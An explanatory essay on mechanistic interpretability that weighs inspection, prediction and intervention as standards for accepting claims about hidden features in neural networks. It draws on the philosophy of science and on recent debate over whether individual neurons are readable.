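# When to accept a claim about a hidden feature in a neural network: inspection, prediction and intervention

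## What a hidden feature is and why it cannot be directly observed

An artificial neural network is a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by computing many intermediate numbers. Engineers choose its layout and training procedure, but nobody writes the resulting computation by hand, because training adjusts millions or billions of internal weights until the network does its task well. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that tries to work out how a trained network gets from input to output. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) spells out the working assumption that most of these researchers share, which is that the intermediate numbers encode the states of internal variables, and that successive layers transform and combine those variables in ways a person could in principle follow.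 Researchers call such a variable a feature.

In a well-known early example, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017) describes a single unit in a network trained to generate reviews. Its values formed two clearly separate clusters, one for positive film reviews and one for negative. A single cut-off on the unit's value sorted the reviews with 92.3% accuracy, and a classifier with access to the whole network did only 0.58 percentage points better. This accuracy alone does not establish that the network has a sentiment feature, though that is a natural conclusion. Researchers disagree about what would justify it.

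### Activations, neurons and directions

A neural network is made up of layers of units called neurons. When the network processes an input, each neuron produces a number called its activation. A language model splits text into words and word fragments called tokens, and each neuron has one activation per token. A layer of 1,000 neurons therefore produces a list of 1,000 numbers for each token, which is convenient to treat as a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions.

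A direction in this space is a weighted combination of the activations, such as 0.6 times one neuron's activation plus 0.8 times another's. The influential essay *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed that features correspond to directions. A single neuron is the special case where one weight is 1 and all the others are 0.

These numbers are easy to get. The software that runs the network can print every activation for every input, and once somebody has chosen a direction, its value can be calculated from them. A feature is a hypothesis that the network uses this particular combination of activations, out of infinitely many, and that the combination stands for a particular thing. The printout doesn't show whether either part is true. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a network's parameters to a compiled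 computer program, whose machine instructions a reverse engineer has to work out. Even with a complete dump of such a program's memory, an engineer must still infer which bytes hold an account balance.

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of "feature". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three. The first counts any function of the input, which would include arbitrary mixtures. The second counts only properties that humans can understand, which would exclude any unfamiliar chemical structure a protein-folding network might have discovered. They tentatively prefer the third, "a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron", though they admit that it is slightly circular. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a feature more strictly, as a geometric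 structure in the activations that both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it.

A drawback of the more demanding definitions is that each fixes in advance what kind of evidence matters. A less demanding definition leaves that open by treating a feature as an internal variable, usually a neuron or a direction, that a researcher says the network represents. A feature is readable if a person can also say what it means after inspecting it, but this definition doesn't require that.

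### In what sense a feature is unobservable

Philosophers of science call a thing unobservable when scientists infer it from their measurements rather than measuring it directly. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives fields, wavefunctions, genes and quarks as examples, and notes that the logical positivists, a philosophical movement of the early twentieth century, distrusted commitments to such things. The debate has continued between scientific realists, who hold that a successful theory gives reason to believe in the unobservable things it describes, and instrumentalists, who hold that theories are tools for prediction and need not describe real hidden things. Philosophers also disagree about where observation stops, and a bacterium seen through a microscope is a standard borderline case.

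*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls features "unseen entities that we must posit and discover like subatomic particles". The reasoning has the same form in both cases, since researchers explain what they can see by something they cannot. But they need to infer for different reasons. Nineteenth-century chemists lacked data because they could not register individual atoms, whereas an interpretability researcher has all the data but lacks the right description of it. A feature is unobservable in the sense that it has to be inferred, and a better instrument would not change that.

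### The additive model and the rotation example

Most work on features starts from a simple picture of how a layer stores them. Suppose a layer has m neurons and holds d features. Write h for the list of activations and f for the list of feature values, so that f₁ is the strength of one feature on the present input, f₂ the strength of another, and so on. Each feature has its own direction, w₁, w₂ and so on, and the activations are the sum of the directions, each scaled by the strength of its feature:

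h = Wf = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

Here W is the table of numbers whose columns are the feature directions. The features may be complicated functions of the input, but the last step, from feature values to activations, has to be this simple.

The researcher sees h and wants W and f. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an example to separate ideas that people often confuse, and the same example shows why finding W and f is difficult. A layer has two neurons and two features, "car" and "cat". In the simplest arrangement, each feature has its own neuron. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees changes the car direction to (0.71, 0.71) and the cat direction to (−0.71, 0.71).

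| Feature values | Activations, one neuron per feature | Activations after the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| car 1, cat 0 | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| car 0, cat 1 | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| car 3, cat 1 | (3, 1) | (1.41, 2.83) |

After the rotation, both neurons respond to both cars and cats, so each one looks like a mixture when examined alone. The layer has still lost no information. We can recover the car value in the last row by multiplying each activation by the matching component of the car direction and adding the results: 0.71 × 1.41 + 0.71 × 2.83 = 3. The same calculation with the cat direction gives −0.71 × 1.41 + 0.71 × 2.83 = 1.

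So the activations and the formula do not determine which variables the layer holds. The activations (1.41, 2.83) are consistent with "car 3, cat 1", but also with two other variables, one per neuron, whose values are 1.41 and 2.83. Up to scale, those variables are "car minus cat" and "car plus cat". Elhage and colleagues remark that cat and car look like features while their sum and difference look like mixtures. The arithmetic does not support that judgement, though most people would share it. For any invertible matrix A, the activations Wf equal (WA⁻¹)(Af), so every such A gives a rival set of features that reproduces the recordings perfectly.

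The construction of the network sometimes helps us choose between equally good descriptions of its features. Many layers apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes training more likely to line features up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it. Other parts of a network have no such function. Elhage and colleagues point out that in these parts, one can apply a random invertible transformation to the activations and its inverse to the weights that come next, and get an identical model whose individual units represent entirely different things.

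Statistics can help too. If cars and cats each appear rarely and seldom together, a plot of the two activations over many images will show most points along two diagonal lines, which reveal the feature directions. This inference assumes that each feature is usually absent. The general issue is identifiability, which means that the available evidence fits only one explanation, apart from harmless differences such as the order or scale of the features.

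### Superposition and the tools for finding features

Neurons in real networks also mix features, on a larger scale. A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things. Olah and colleagues found one in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons seem to be typical in language models. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cites an attempt to use GPT-4 to write short explanations of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of a neuron's variation in only 5,203 cases, under 2% of the total.

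The favoured explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than a layer has dimensions by using overlapping directions. An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. Because the directions overlap, reading one feature picks up traces of others, though this interference is low if few features are active at once. A network with superposition must have polysemantic neurons, but they can also occur without it, as in the rotation example, where there are exactly as many features as neurons. Barez and colleagues therefore still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and some researchers suspect that the field has diagnosed it too readily.

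If features overlap in this way, no rotation will separate them, so researchers need other methods. One is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that they train to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned list. Each entry is a candidate feature. Researchers don't have to name the features in advance, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the method still depends on theory, because anyone who uses an SAE has already assumed that features are directions and that each is rarely active.

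With a probe, the researcher instead names a property first and trains a simple classifier or numerical predictor to read it from the activations. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a probe for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model that can detect when a line of fixed-width text is full. This requires some count of the characters since the last line break. A linear probe on an early layer predicted that count with an R² of 0.985, accounting for 98.5% of the variation. The probe predicts the count accurately from a single direction, but the model represents it along a curve. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 twist through about six dimensions, and ten learned features each cover a stretch of the curve, with one responding at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65.

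With three other tools, researchers change the activations and observe the effect on the output. Ablation removes or neutralises a component. When Gurnee and colleagues erased the dimensions that carry the character count, the model's predictions got much worse only where a line break came next. Patching copies activations from one run of the network into another. Gurnee and colleagues used a version of this on a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long. Replacing the activations typical of that count with those typical of other counts was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

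Steering adds a direction to a model's activations to change its output in a chosen way, such as making a chat model more or less likely to refuse requests. Barez and colleagues caution that successful steering with a refusal direction does not show that the direction is the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

### Presence, label and use

Someone who says "this direction is the network's sentiment feature" is claiming that the direction contains information about sentiment, that "sentiment" is the right label for what it carries, and that the network uses the direction when it produces its output. Each of these claims can be true while another is false, and much confusion in the literature comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for all three.

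Presence is the easiest of the three to establish. Activations are computed from the input, so they carry a lot of information about it whether or not later parts of the network use that information. A successful probe therefore shows little more than presence. A failed probe doesn't show absence, because the information may be there in a form the probe can't read. The survey by Shi and colleagues gives a small example in which a single neuron holds two features, each either on or off, as h = f₁ − f₂. No linear probe can account for more than half the variation in either feature, however rare they are, but a decoder that clips negative values to zero approaches perfect recovery as the features become rarer.

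The label is a claim about what the neuron means, but a neuron can correlate with many things at once. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) gives the example of an apparent dog-head detector, which might detect only an ear, or fur parting in a certain way, or something with no intrinsic link to dogs that happens to appear with them in photographs. The possible alternatives are endless, so researchers cannot test them all. The same doubt applies to the sentiment unit. It might track the number of stars the reviewer would give, or merely the density of words of praise, and its 92.3% accuracy is consistent with either of these as well as with sentiment.

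People can also lack the right label. A reader's comment on the Alignment Forum post imagines a researcher who knows little physics studying a direction that tracks entropy. Its value rises when things get warmer and also when two gases mix, so the researcher dismisses it as polysemantic. Gurnee and colleagues had a milder form of this problem. Their first attempts with probes and patching made almost no progress, in hindsight because they were probing for quantities that differed from the ones the model represents cleanly.

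The word "feature" adds confusion because people use it both for the thing inside the network and for the property of the world that it supposedly represents. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend a distinction from philosophy of mind between the vehicle of a representation (here the neuron or direction) and its content (such as cars, sentiment or a count). An experiment can identify the vehicle without establishing its content.

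Use concerns cause and effect inside the network, and a feature can be present without being used, or used where probes detect little of it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both cases in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the parts of the representation that correspond to the objects flipped the answer, though probes could recover little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from those parts, but patching them no longer affected the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) similarly reports that, in a model that gives true-or-false answers, many of the SAE features on which a probe relied most heavily did not drive the model's output.

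Some philosophers would withhold the word "representation" until there is evidence that several criteria are met. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three from a 2023 paper by Harding: the activations must carry information about a property, the network must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent. The last criterion can be tested directly by patching the activations for a property into a run where the input lacks it. The network should then predictably behave as if the property were there. This links the feature's label to how the network uses the feature, which neither a probe nor an ablation does alone. It also makes the verdict depend on the task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that the same pattern of activations may then count as a representation for one task but not for another, which makes claims about what a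 network represents less general.

### How a network differs from an atom

A neural network is in most respects much easier to study than anything in physics or biology. Researchers can record every unit on as many inputs as they like, without noise, and return to the same units later. They know every connection and its strength. They can set any activation to any value and repeat the experiment with an identical result. Separate laboratories can also study the same neuron, which neuroscientists have never been able to do for long. For example, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* mentions neuron 4c:447 in InceptionV1, which the author and colleagues all know as a car detector.

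Researchers can also build a control, an untrained copy of the network with the same layout and random weights. If a method finds equally convincing features in this copy, its findings in the trained network are much weaker evidence. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

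Understanding has lagged behind this access. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare researchers to a physicist who can see and move every atom in a system but cannot explain the system. Exact intervention is of limited help when researchers do not know which of infinitely many directions to intervene on.

Physicists can rely on every electron being alike, so a measurement in one laboratory bears on electrons everywhere, and agreement between very different experiments helped persuade people that electrons exist. Researchers have no such assurance that features are alike across neural networks. Barez and colleagues consider the evidence that separately trained networks arrive at the same internal representations fragile. Williams and colleagues doubt that even a single network has one correct decomposition to discover, given that biologists study cells, organs and organisms without calling any one level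 the true one.

### The question and four answers to it

We could use any of four standards to decide whether there is good reason to accept that a network has a particular feature. Under the first, inspection, we accept the claim when people can picture the feature or tell what it means from examples, a property called visualisability. Under the second, prediction, we accept it when we can use the feature to predict what the network will do, preferably also on out-of-distribution inputs, which differ in kind from the training data. Under the third, intervention, we accept it when changing the feature changes the network's behaviour as expected. This standard is related to entity realism, the philosophical view that we should believe in an unobservable thing once we can use it to produce other effects. The fourth and most demanding standard requires several different tests to agree and to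 rule out the rival explanations.

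## The view that a feature should be open to human inspection

The simplest argument for judging features by inspection comes from the purpose of the field. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the field as reverse engineering a network into algorithms and concepts that humans can understand. A feature that nobody can understand doesn't serve that purpose, even if it accurately reflects what the network does.

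Another argument treats readability as evidence. In the two-neuron example, the recordings alone were not enough to single out "car" and "cat". But if directions picked at random almost never respond to anything a person would recognise, finding one that responds only to cars would be a strange coincidence unless training had led the network to single out cars. The argument depends on that assumption about random directions, which is open to doubt because people are quick to find a theme in any small set of pictures.

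Inspection also tends to come first in practice. Researchers need some idea of what a feature is before they can test a prediction about it, or change it and check for the expected effect, and they usually get that idea by looking at examples.

### Visualisability in physics

Physicists have argued since the nineteenth century about whether a good theory must give people something to picture. In lectures at Johns Hopkins University in 1884, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, said that he could understand a thing if he could make a mechanical model of it. He modelled a molecule as a nest of shells joined by springs to explain why glass bends different colours of light by different amounts. He could not find a model that worked all the way through for James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetic theory of light, and he said this was why he did not understand the theory. Physicists kept Maxwell's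 equations and eventually stopped looking for a mechanism behind them.

The dispute came back with quantum mechanics. In 1925 Werner Heisenberg, Max Born and Pascual Jordan developed matrix mechanics, which relates tables of numbers to the frequencies and intensities of the light that atoms emit and gives no picture of how an electron moves. Erwin Schrödinger admitted in a 1926 paper that its difficult algebra and lack of *Anschaulichkeit* had put him off, even repelled him. (The German word means being easy both to visualise and to grasp intuitively.) His own theory described the electron as a wave. But he argued in the same paper that the two theories were mathematically equivalent, and if so, no experiment could give a reason to prefer the one that was easier to picture. His wave was also harder to picture for more than one electron, because the wave for two electrons needs a space of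 six dimensions instead of the three of ordinary space.

Heisenberg replied in 1927, in the paper that introduced the uncertainty principle, by redefining *anschaulich* without requiring a mental image. Under his definition, we have an *anschaulich* understanding of a theory when we can predict its experimental consequences qualitatively in all simple cases and have checked that it contains no contradictions.

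A feature could meet Heisenberg's condition even if nobody can picture it. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in a line along a curve in six dimensions, which nobody can picture. But someone who knows about the curve can foresee, without calculation, that moving the count closer to the line's limit will make a line break more likely. Heisenberg's condition is close to judging features by prediction, except that people must be able to make the prediction in their heads, so a computer's forecast would not count.

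The philosopher Henk de Regt made a similar condition part of a general account of understanding, most fully in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017). He calls a theory intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, anyone who pictures a gas as Ludwig Boltzmann did, as molecules bouncing around in a sealed container, can see that heating makes the molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often and the pressure rises. But a physicist with years of practice may foresee consequences just as easily from the algebra, so de Regt treats visualisability as an aid to understanding rather than a requirement.

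De Regt's account supports a moderate version of the inspection view for features. Readable features are worth having because people can reason with them, and someone who can't read one may only lack practice. But the account is about understanding, and it gives no reason to infer that the network uses a feature because a person can read it.

### How researchers inspect a neuron

The usual way to inspect a neuron in an image network is to find out what activates it most. Researchers can build such an image from scratch, a method called feature visualisation. They start from random noise. The network processes the noise, and the software records the neuron's activation a(x), where x is the list of pixel values. The software then calculates the gradient ∇a(x), which gives the effect on the activation of a small change to each pixel, and moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises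 the activation:

x_new = x + η∇a(x)

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. The network's weights stay fixed and only the image changes. After hundreds of repetitions, the image usually activates the neuron far more strongly than any photograph does.

If a neuron just took a weighted sum of the pixels, no search would be necessary, because among all images of a given overall strength, the one that maximises the sum has the same pattern as the weights. Neurons in deeper layers have no such formula, and an unconstrained search often produces a fine speckle that excites the neuron but means nothing to a person. Researchers therefore add constraints, such as penalising abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, or shifting and rotating the image slightly between steps so that only robust patterns survive. These constraints make the images readable, partly by building in the researchers'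 idea of what a natural image looks like.

Researchers also run a large collection of photographs through the network and examine the few dozen that activate the neuron most. A photograph shows many things at once, so it can be unclear which of them the neuron responds to. Suppose the top photographs all show buildings against the sky. If the image grown from noise has walls and windows but no sky, "building" is the better label.

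Careful audits also look at both ends of a neuron's activation range. After the rotation in the car and cat example, the first neuron computes "car minus cat". Its highest activations all come from cars, so it would look like a pure car detector under both methods. The cats would appear only among its most negative activations.

For language models, researchers rely mostly on top-activating examples, which are passages of text, because they cannot change a word by a small amount as they can a pixel. They often have another language model write the label from these passages, as in the experiment on GPT-2's neurons.

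*Zoom In* compares these methods to the early microscope. Robert Hooke's drawings of 1665 revealed an unexpected world of cells, and Olah and colleagues hoped that looking closely at neurons would open up a new science in the same way. They claimed that features are the basic units of networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits recur in different networks. They knew these claims could be wrong, and modelled them on three claims that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims are still accepted, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly mistaken.

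### Whether people observe a feature when they visualise it

Philosophers disagree about whether people really see anything through a microscope. Bas van Fraassen counts as observable only what the unaided senses can detect. In *Do We See Through a Microscope?* (1981), Ian Hacking argued that biologists have good grounds for believing in much of what a microscope shows them, and that these grounds do not depend on a theory of how the instrument works.

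One of Hacking's arguments relies on independent instruments. Under an electron microscope, blood platelets contain small dense bodies, which could be artefacts. Technicians can fix the platelets to a marked grid and re-examine them with a fluorescence microscope, which relies on quite different physics. The bodies turn up in the same places. It would be a preposterous coincidence if two unrelated physical processes produced the same false pattern.

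Hacking's other argument is about how the grid is made. Its makers draw a large grid in ink with a letter in each square, shrink it photographically until it is too small to see, and deposit metal along the lines. Someone who looks at the finished grid through a microscope sees the same squares and letters. People made the grid to have that structure, so they know the microscope shows it correctly.

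Feature visualisation and top-activating photographs only partly pass the test of independent instruments. Their typical errors differ, since photographs include whatever tends to appear alongside the thing of interest, while synthetic images can reflect the constraints that made them legible. But both methods examine only the inputs that activate the neuron most and rely on a person to label them, so both can miss what weaker activations would show or lead the person to see a pattern that isn't there. Their agreement is also less specific than in Hacking's example, where two microscopes show many dots in the same positions. That is unlikely to happen by chance, but two sets of images could more easily both happen to look vaguely like dogs.

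Olah and colleagues came closer to Hacking's standard with curve detectors, neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curved edges at a particular angle. The neurons responded to curves in optimised images, photographs and artificial drawings. When the researchers gradually rotated a curve, one neuron's activation fell while the activation of a neuron tuned to the next angle rose. They also worked out from the incoming weights how the network detects a curve, and found that later neurons use the curve detectors' outputs to detect circles and other curved shapes. The evidence from weights is valuable because it doesn't depend on which images the researchers chose.

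They also wrote a set of curve-detecting weights by hand. As with Hacking's grid, people made the structure and knew what it was, but this tests the researchers' understanding of the circuit more than it tests the pictures. A closer match would be to hide a known feature in a network and see whether people could identify it from the pictures alone. Stephen Casper and colleagues ran such a test in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), training an image classifier to react to secret triggers and asking people to recognise them in synthesised images. Some of the synthesis tools helped, but none worked dependably for every trigger, so the analogy with the microscope holds only partly here too.

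*Neural Representations Observed* (2018), by Eric Thomson and Gualtiero Piccinini, makes a bolder claim than Hacking's because it concerns representations, not just small objects. Thomson and Piccinini argue that neural representations are as real as neurons or electrical impulses, because experimenters routinely observe and manipulate them in the laboratory. Philosophers had generally treated them as theoretical posits and debated whether neuroscience needs them. In William Newsome's experiments, which are of the kind they describe, monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, and certain neurons fired according to the direction. When the experimenters passed a small current through a cluster of these neurons, the monkeys' judgements shifted towards the direction to which that cluster responded most strongly.

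If the claim carries over to artificial networks, Ayonrinde and Jaburi were wrong to compare features to unseen particles. It carries over best to single neurons, because the architecture defines them in advance, whereas a direction from an SAE is still a hypothesis. Thomson and Piccinini also include manipulation in their definition of observation, so they require more than checking what makes a neuron fire.

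### Cammarata's case that neurons are already readable

Much therefore depends on whether single neurons are readable. The discovery of polysemantic neurons persuaded much of the field that they are not, and researchers turned to SAEs and other learned lists of directions. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that this was a mistake. Cammarata co-authored *Zoom In* and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

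The essay contrasts studying a network's own neurons and circuits with training a second model to approximate an untangled version of the network and studying that instead. The second approach makes sense if superposition has tangled the network. In that case, the network could have combined unrelated concepts in many almost equally good ways, and researchers would learn almost nothing from which concepts share a neuron. Cammarata holds that researchers misread the early examples of tangling, and that people can study the neurons as they are.

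The main evidence from vision is a new version of InceptionV1. When Cammarata and colleagues first studied the original network, they could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata now blames architectural problems that made the later layers "overflow", and weak tools that made the result look worse than it was. The new version has the same model size and training data, but uses methods other engineers have since found to help deep layers learn. Cammarata reports that 99–100% of its last-layer neurons are easily interpretable.

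Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in smaller networks covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger one has separate neurons for particular kinds. If a lack of room causes superposition, the neurons of a small network should instead mix more unrelated things. Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, a forum summary of the essay, describes a harsher test in which Cammarata forced layers down to very few neurons and found that they stayed interpretable. Africa also reports that SAEs mostly found copies of existing neurons.

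These results count against the idea that networks mix unrelated concepts whenever they run short of neurons. They are weaker evidence about the original InceptionV1, because a network with a different architecture may organise itself differently. Cammarata also retrained the original design, which still produces messy late layers, and tracked the neurons that were hardest to interpret over the course of training. These neurons had spread to neighbouring concepts.

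Cammarata uses the term "recursive generalisation" for the process by which a neuron starts with one job and develops related ones. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", went on to detect "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would probably call it polysemantic, but its history makes the connection obvious. If this is common, anyone inspecting a neuron needs to see how it developed as well as what activates it now.

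### What the percentages measure

Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a modern open language model from Alibaba. The audits count neuron poles. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that takes both positive and negative values has two poles, which may have different jobs. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often alongside smaller related ones, about 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% remain unexplained. The essay reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

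Cammarata compares these figures with two from 2023. One comes from *Towards Monosemanticity*, an Anthropic study in which a rater scored how interpretable the neurons in a small one-layer language model were. The other comes from a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI to explain GPT-2's neurons automatically.

| Network | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer language model, 2023 | Rater's score for a neuron, from 0 to 14 | Median of 0: no hypothesis at all |
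| GPT-2, 2023 | Neurons whose written explanation captured more than half of their variation | About 1.7% |
| Retrained InceptionV1, 2026 | Last-layer neurons that are easily interpretable | 99–100% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles with one main job | About 90% |

Each row uses a different measure. The GPT-2 project tested whether a short text could predict how a neuron's activation varies, while the Qwen3-32B audit examined how many functions a pole has. A neuron might have one clear function and still vary in ways that no short text captures, so it could fail by the earlier measure and pass by the later one. The models and tools also changed. Finding out how much of the rise from 1.7% to 90% comes from better networks would require applying one measure to both the old and new networks.

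Cammarata also acknowledges that the share of single-job neurons depends on where the auditor sets certain thresholds. An important one is how weak an activation can be and still count. One neuron in the essay fires strongly for Donald Trump and weakly for MAGA hats and people connected with Trump. Another fires for the *Titanic*, and weakly for voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the period. An auditor who includes the weak activations will count more jobs, though mostly related ones. Based on strong activations alone, in small samples, Cammarata estimates that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures.

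Auditors must also decide what counts as one thing, for example whether closely related idioms in two languages are one job or two. Cammarata doubts that a single score matters much, and kept it in because early reviewers felt lost without one. That attitude is reasonable for someone exploring a network, but it is more of a problem for anyone who wants to use readability as a standard of acceptance, because two careful people could agree on every fact about when a neuron fires and still reach different verdicts.

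The tools can also mislead. The software listed several "unrelated jobs" for the *Titanic* neuron, but closer examination showed that the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next. The software missed this because it used only the preceding text.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give a cleaner example of the same thing from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron is active on prompts about a password-cracking program and on prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. The prompts seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the output (the program is called John the Ripper). An automated description of the neuron, based on the text that activates it, does not mention John. In a wider sample of outputs, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1%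 or fewer of cases. Some of the field's pessimism about neurons may therefore have come from inspecting the text that activates them instead of what they add to the output.

### The car feature among the dog neurons

Cammarata's essay withdraws a well-known finding. In 2019 Cammarata and Olah traced how InceptionV1 recognises cars. One layer has a clear car detector, built from neurons for windows, car bodies and wheels. In the next layer, where they expected another car detector, the car neuron connected strongly to a group of neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs.

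*Zoom In* presented this circuit in 2020 as a sign that polysemantic neurons are in some sense deliberate, and introduced the word "superposition" for the phenomenon. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same part of a picture, so the network could save space by using the dog neurons for both. A later layer could then recover the car from the combination of dog neurons that was active, although the car would correspond to a direction that no single neuron reveals.

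This explanation requires something later in the network to read the combination, and Cammarata now reports that nothing does. The connections from the car neuron to the dog neurons are real, but Cammarata attributes them to ordinary generalisation and composition, in which later neurons reuse earlier ones that are partly relevant. This was also the only such circuit that *Zoom In* showed and the only one Cammarata ever saw, and to Cammarata's knowledge nobody has published a second.

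The mistake was to assume that the network used the information about cars because that information reached the dog neurons. The pictures made it easy to imagine why it was there, but nobody had shown that the network later recovered it. Inspecting connections rather than images corrected the error. The episode therefore gives some support to looking inside networks, but less to accepting a feature because a picture of it makes sense. Two of the field's most experienced readers of neurons looked at this circuit and for years believed an explanation that Cammarata now rejects.

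Cammarata also reinterprets the most famous polysemantic neuron, which responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, the new explanation is that the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. This is plausible, but a clever person can find something in common between almost any two things, so the explanation needs testing. One could show the network V shapes that belong to neither cats nor cars, and cats and cars with the V removed.

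Withdrawing these examples does not refute superposition in general, because Elhage and colleagues produced it in small artificial networks. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream of typical language models, but not in the neurons. The residual stream is a running list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds its own results to. Linsefors argues that the need for compression is much greater there than in the neurons, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If that is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons while researchers still need SAEs or something similar to make sense of what passes between the layers.

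### Replies to the essay

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reported that the essay had split the field. Some readers praised it as a landmark in the history of science. However, according to *Media Monitor*'s summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that it was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture significantly. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI alignment theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. Cammarata accepts that some people have taken the claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still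 an open question.

Potts had a fair point in October, when the figures for language models came from preliminary audits, but three weeks later Goodfire published measurements. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. They found that most neurons have either a single role or one role whose effects far outweigh those of the others. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and another model could use them to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a given passage. The agents could also compose texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Composing such texts is the nearest equivalent in language to growing an image from noise.

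The 95% comes from a comparison with random text, which makes the task fairly easy. Most random passages have nothing to do with Colorado, so even a rough description of a Colorado neuron would score well. Tigges and colleagues' conclusion is also more cautious than Cammarata's title. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and claim only that a neuron's important activations serve a few functions that a short description can capture.

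Hilton's objection is harder to answer because it concerns the whole network. The percentage of neurons that people can read doesn't measure how much of the network's workings they understand, since someone could know what each neuron means without knowing what the neurons do together. Tigges and colleagues found that they could remove the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations at each step with only a 2.9% increase in the model's prediction error. This offers some hope, because it suggests that a reader could ignore most of the network at any one moment.

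inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested this on 23 open models by measuring how many neurons each must keep per token to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs rises from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000. At one label per second, a person would need more than three days to read them all, for a single token. An explanation of one particular behaviour may require far fewer, and inneratom-ai credits earlier work by the research group Transluce with showing that circuits made of neurons can be both small and faithful. Still, the trend is discouraging for anyone who hopes to understand a large model by reading its neurons one at a time.

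inneratom-ai also found that expert neurons can look more selective than they are. A component called the router decides which tokens each expert receives, so a neuron in that expert may seem to respond only to a narrow topic because it rarely encounters anything else. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective as the router's own sorting did. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

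testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, compares Goodfire's results with the original aims of the field, which included anticipating harmful behaviour that nobody has yet seen. Researchers label a neuron from the text they happen to show it. A label that fits ordinary text very well may say little about the unusual inputs on which such behaviour would first appear.

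None of these replies directly tests the figure of 90%. inneratom-ai plans to do so with a labelling study.

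## The view that a feature should be judged by what it predicts

On the predictive view, researchers should accept a feature to the extent that it helps them predict what the network will do, and they need not commit to anything further. Some of the best evidence that neurons are readable is evidence about prediction. The 95% that Tigges and colleagues reported measures how often a model could predict, from a written description, whether a neuron would fire. If a description is credible because it yields correct predictions, it may not matter whether anyone can picture the feature.

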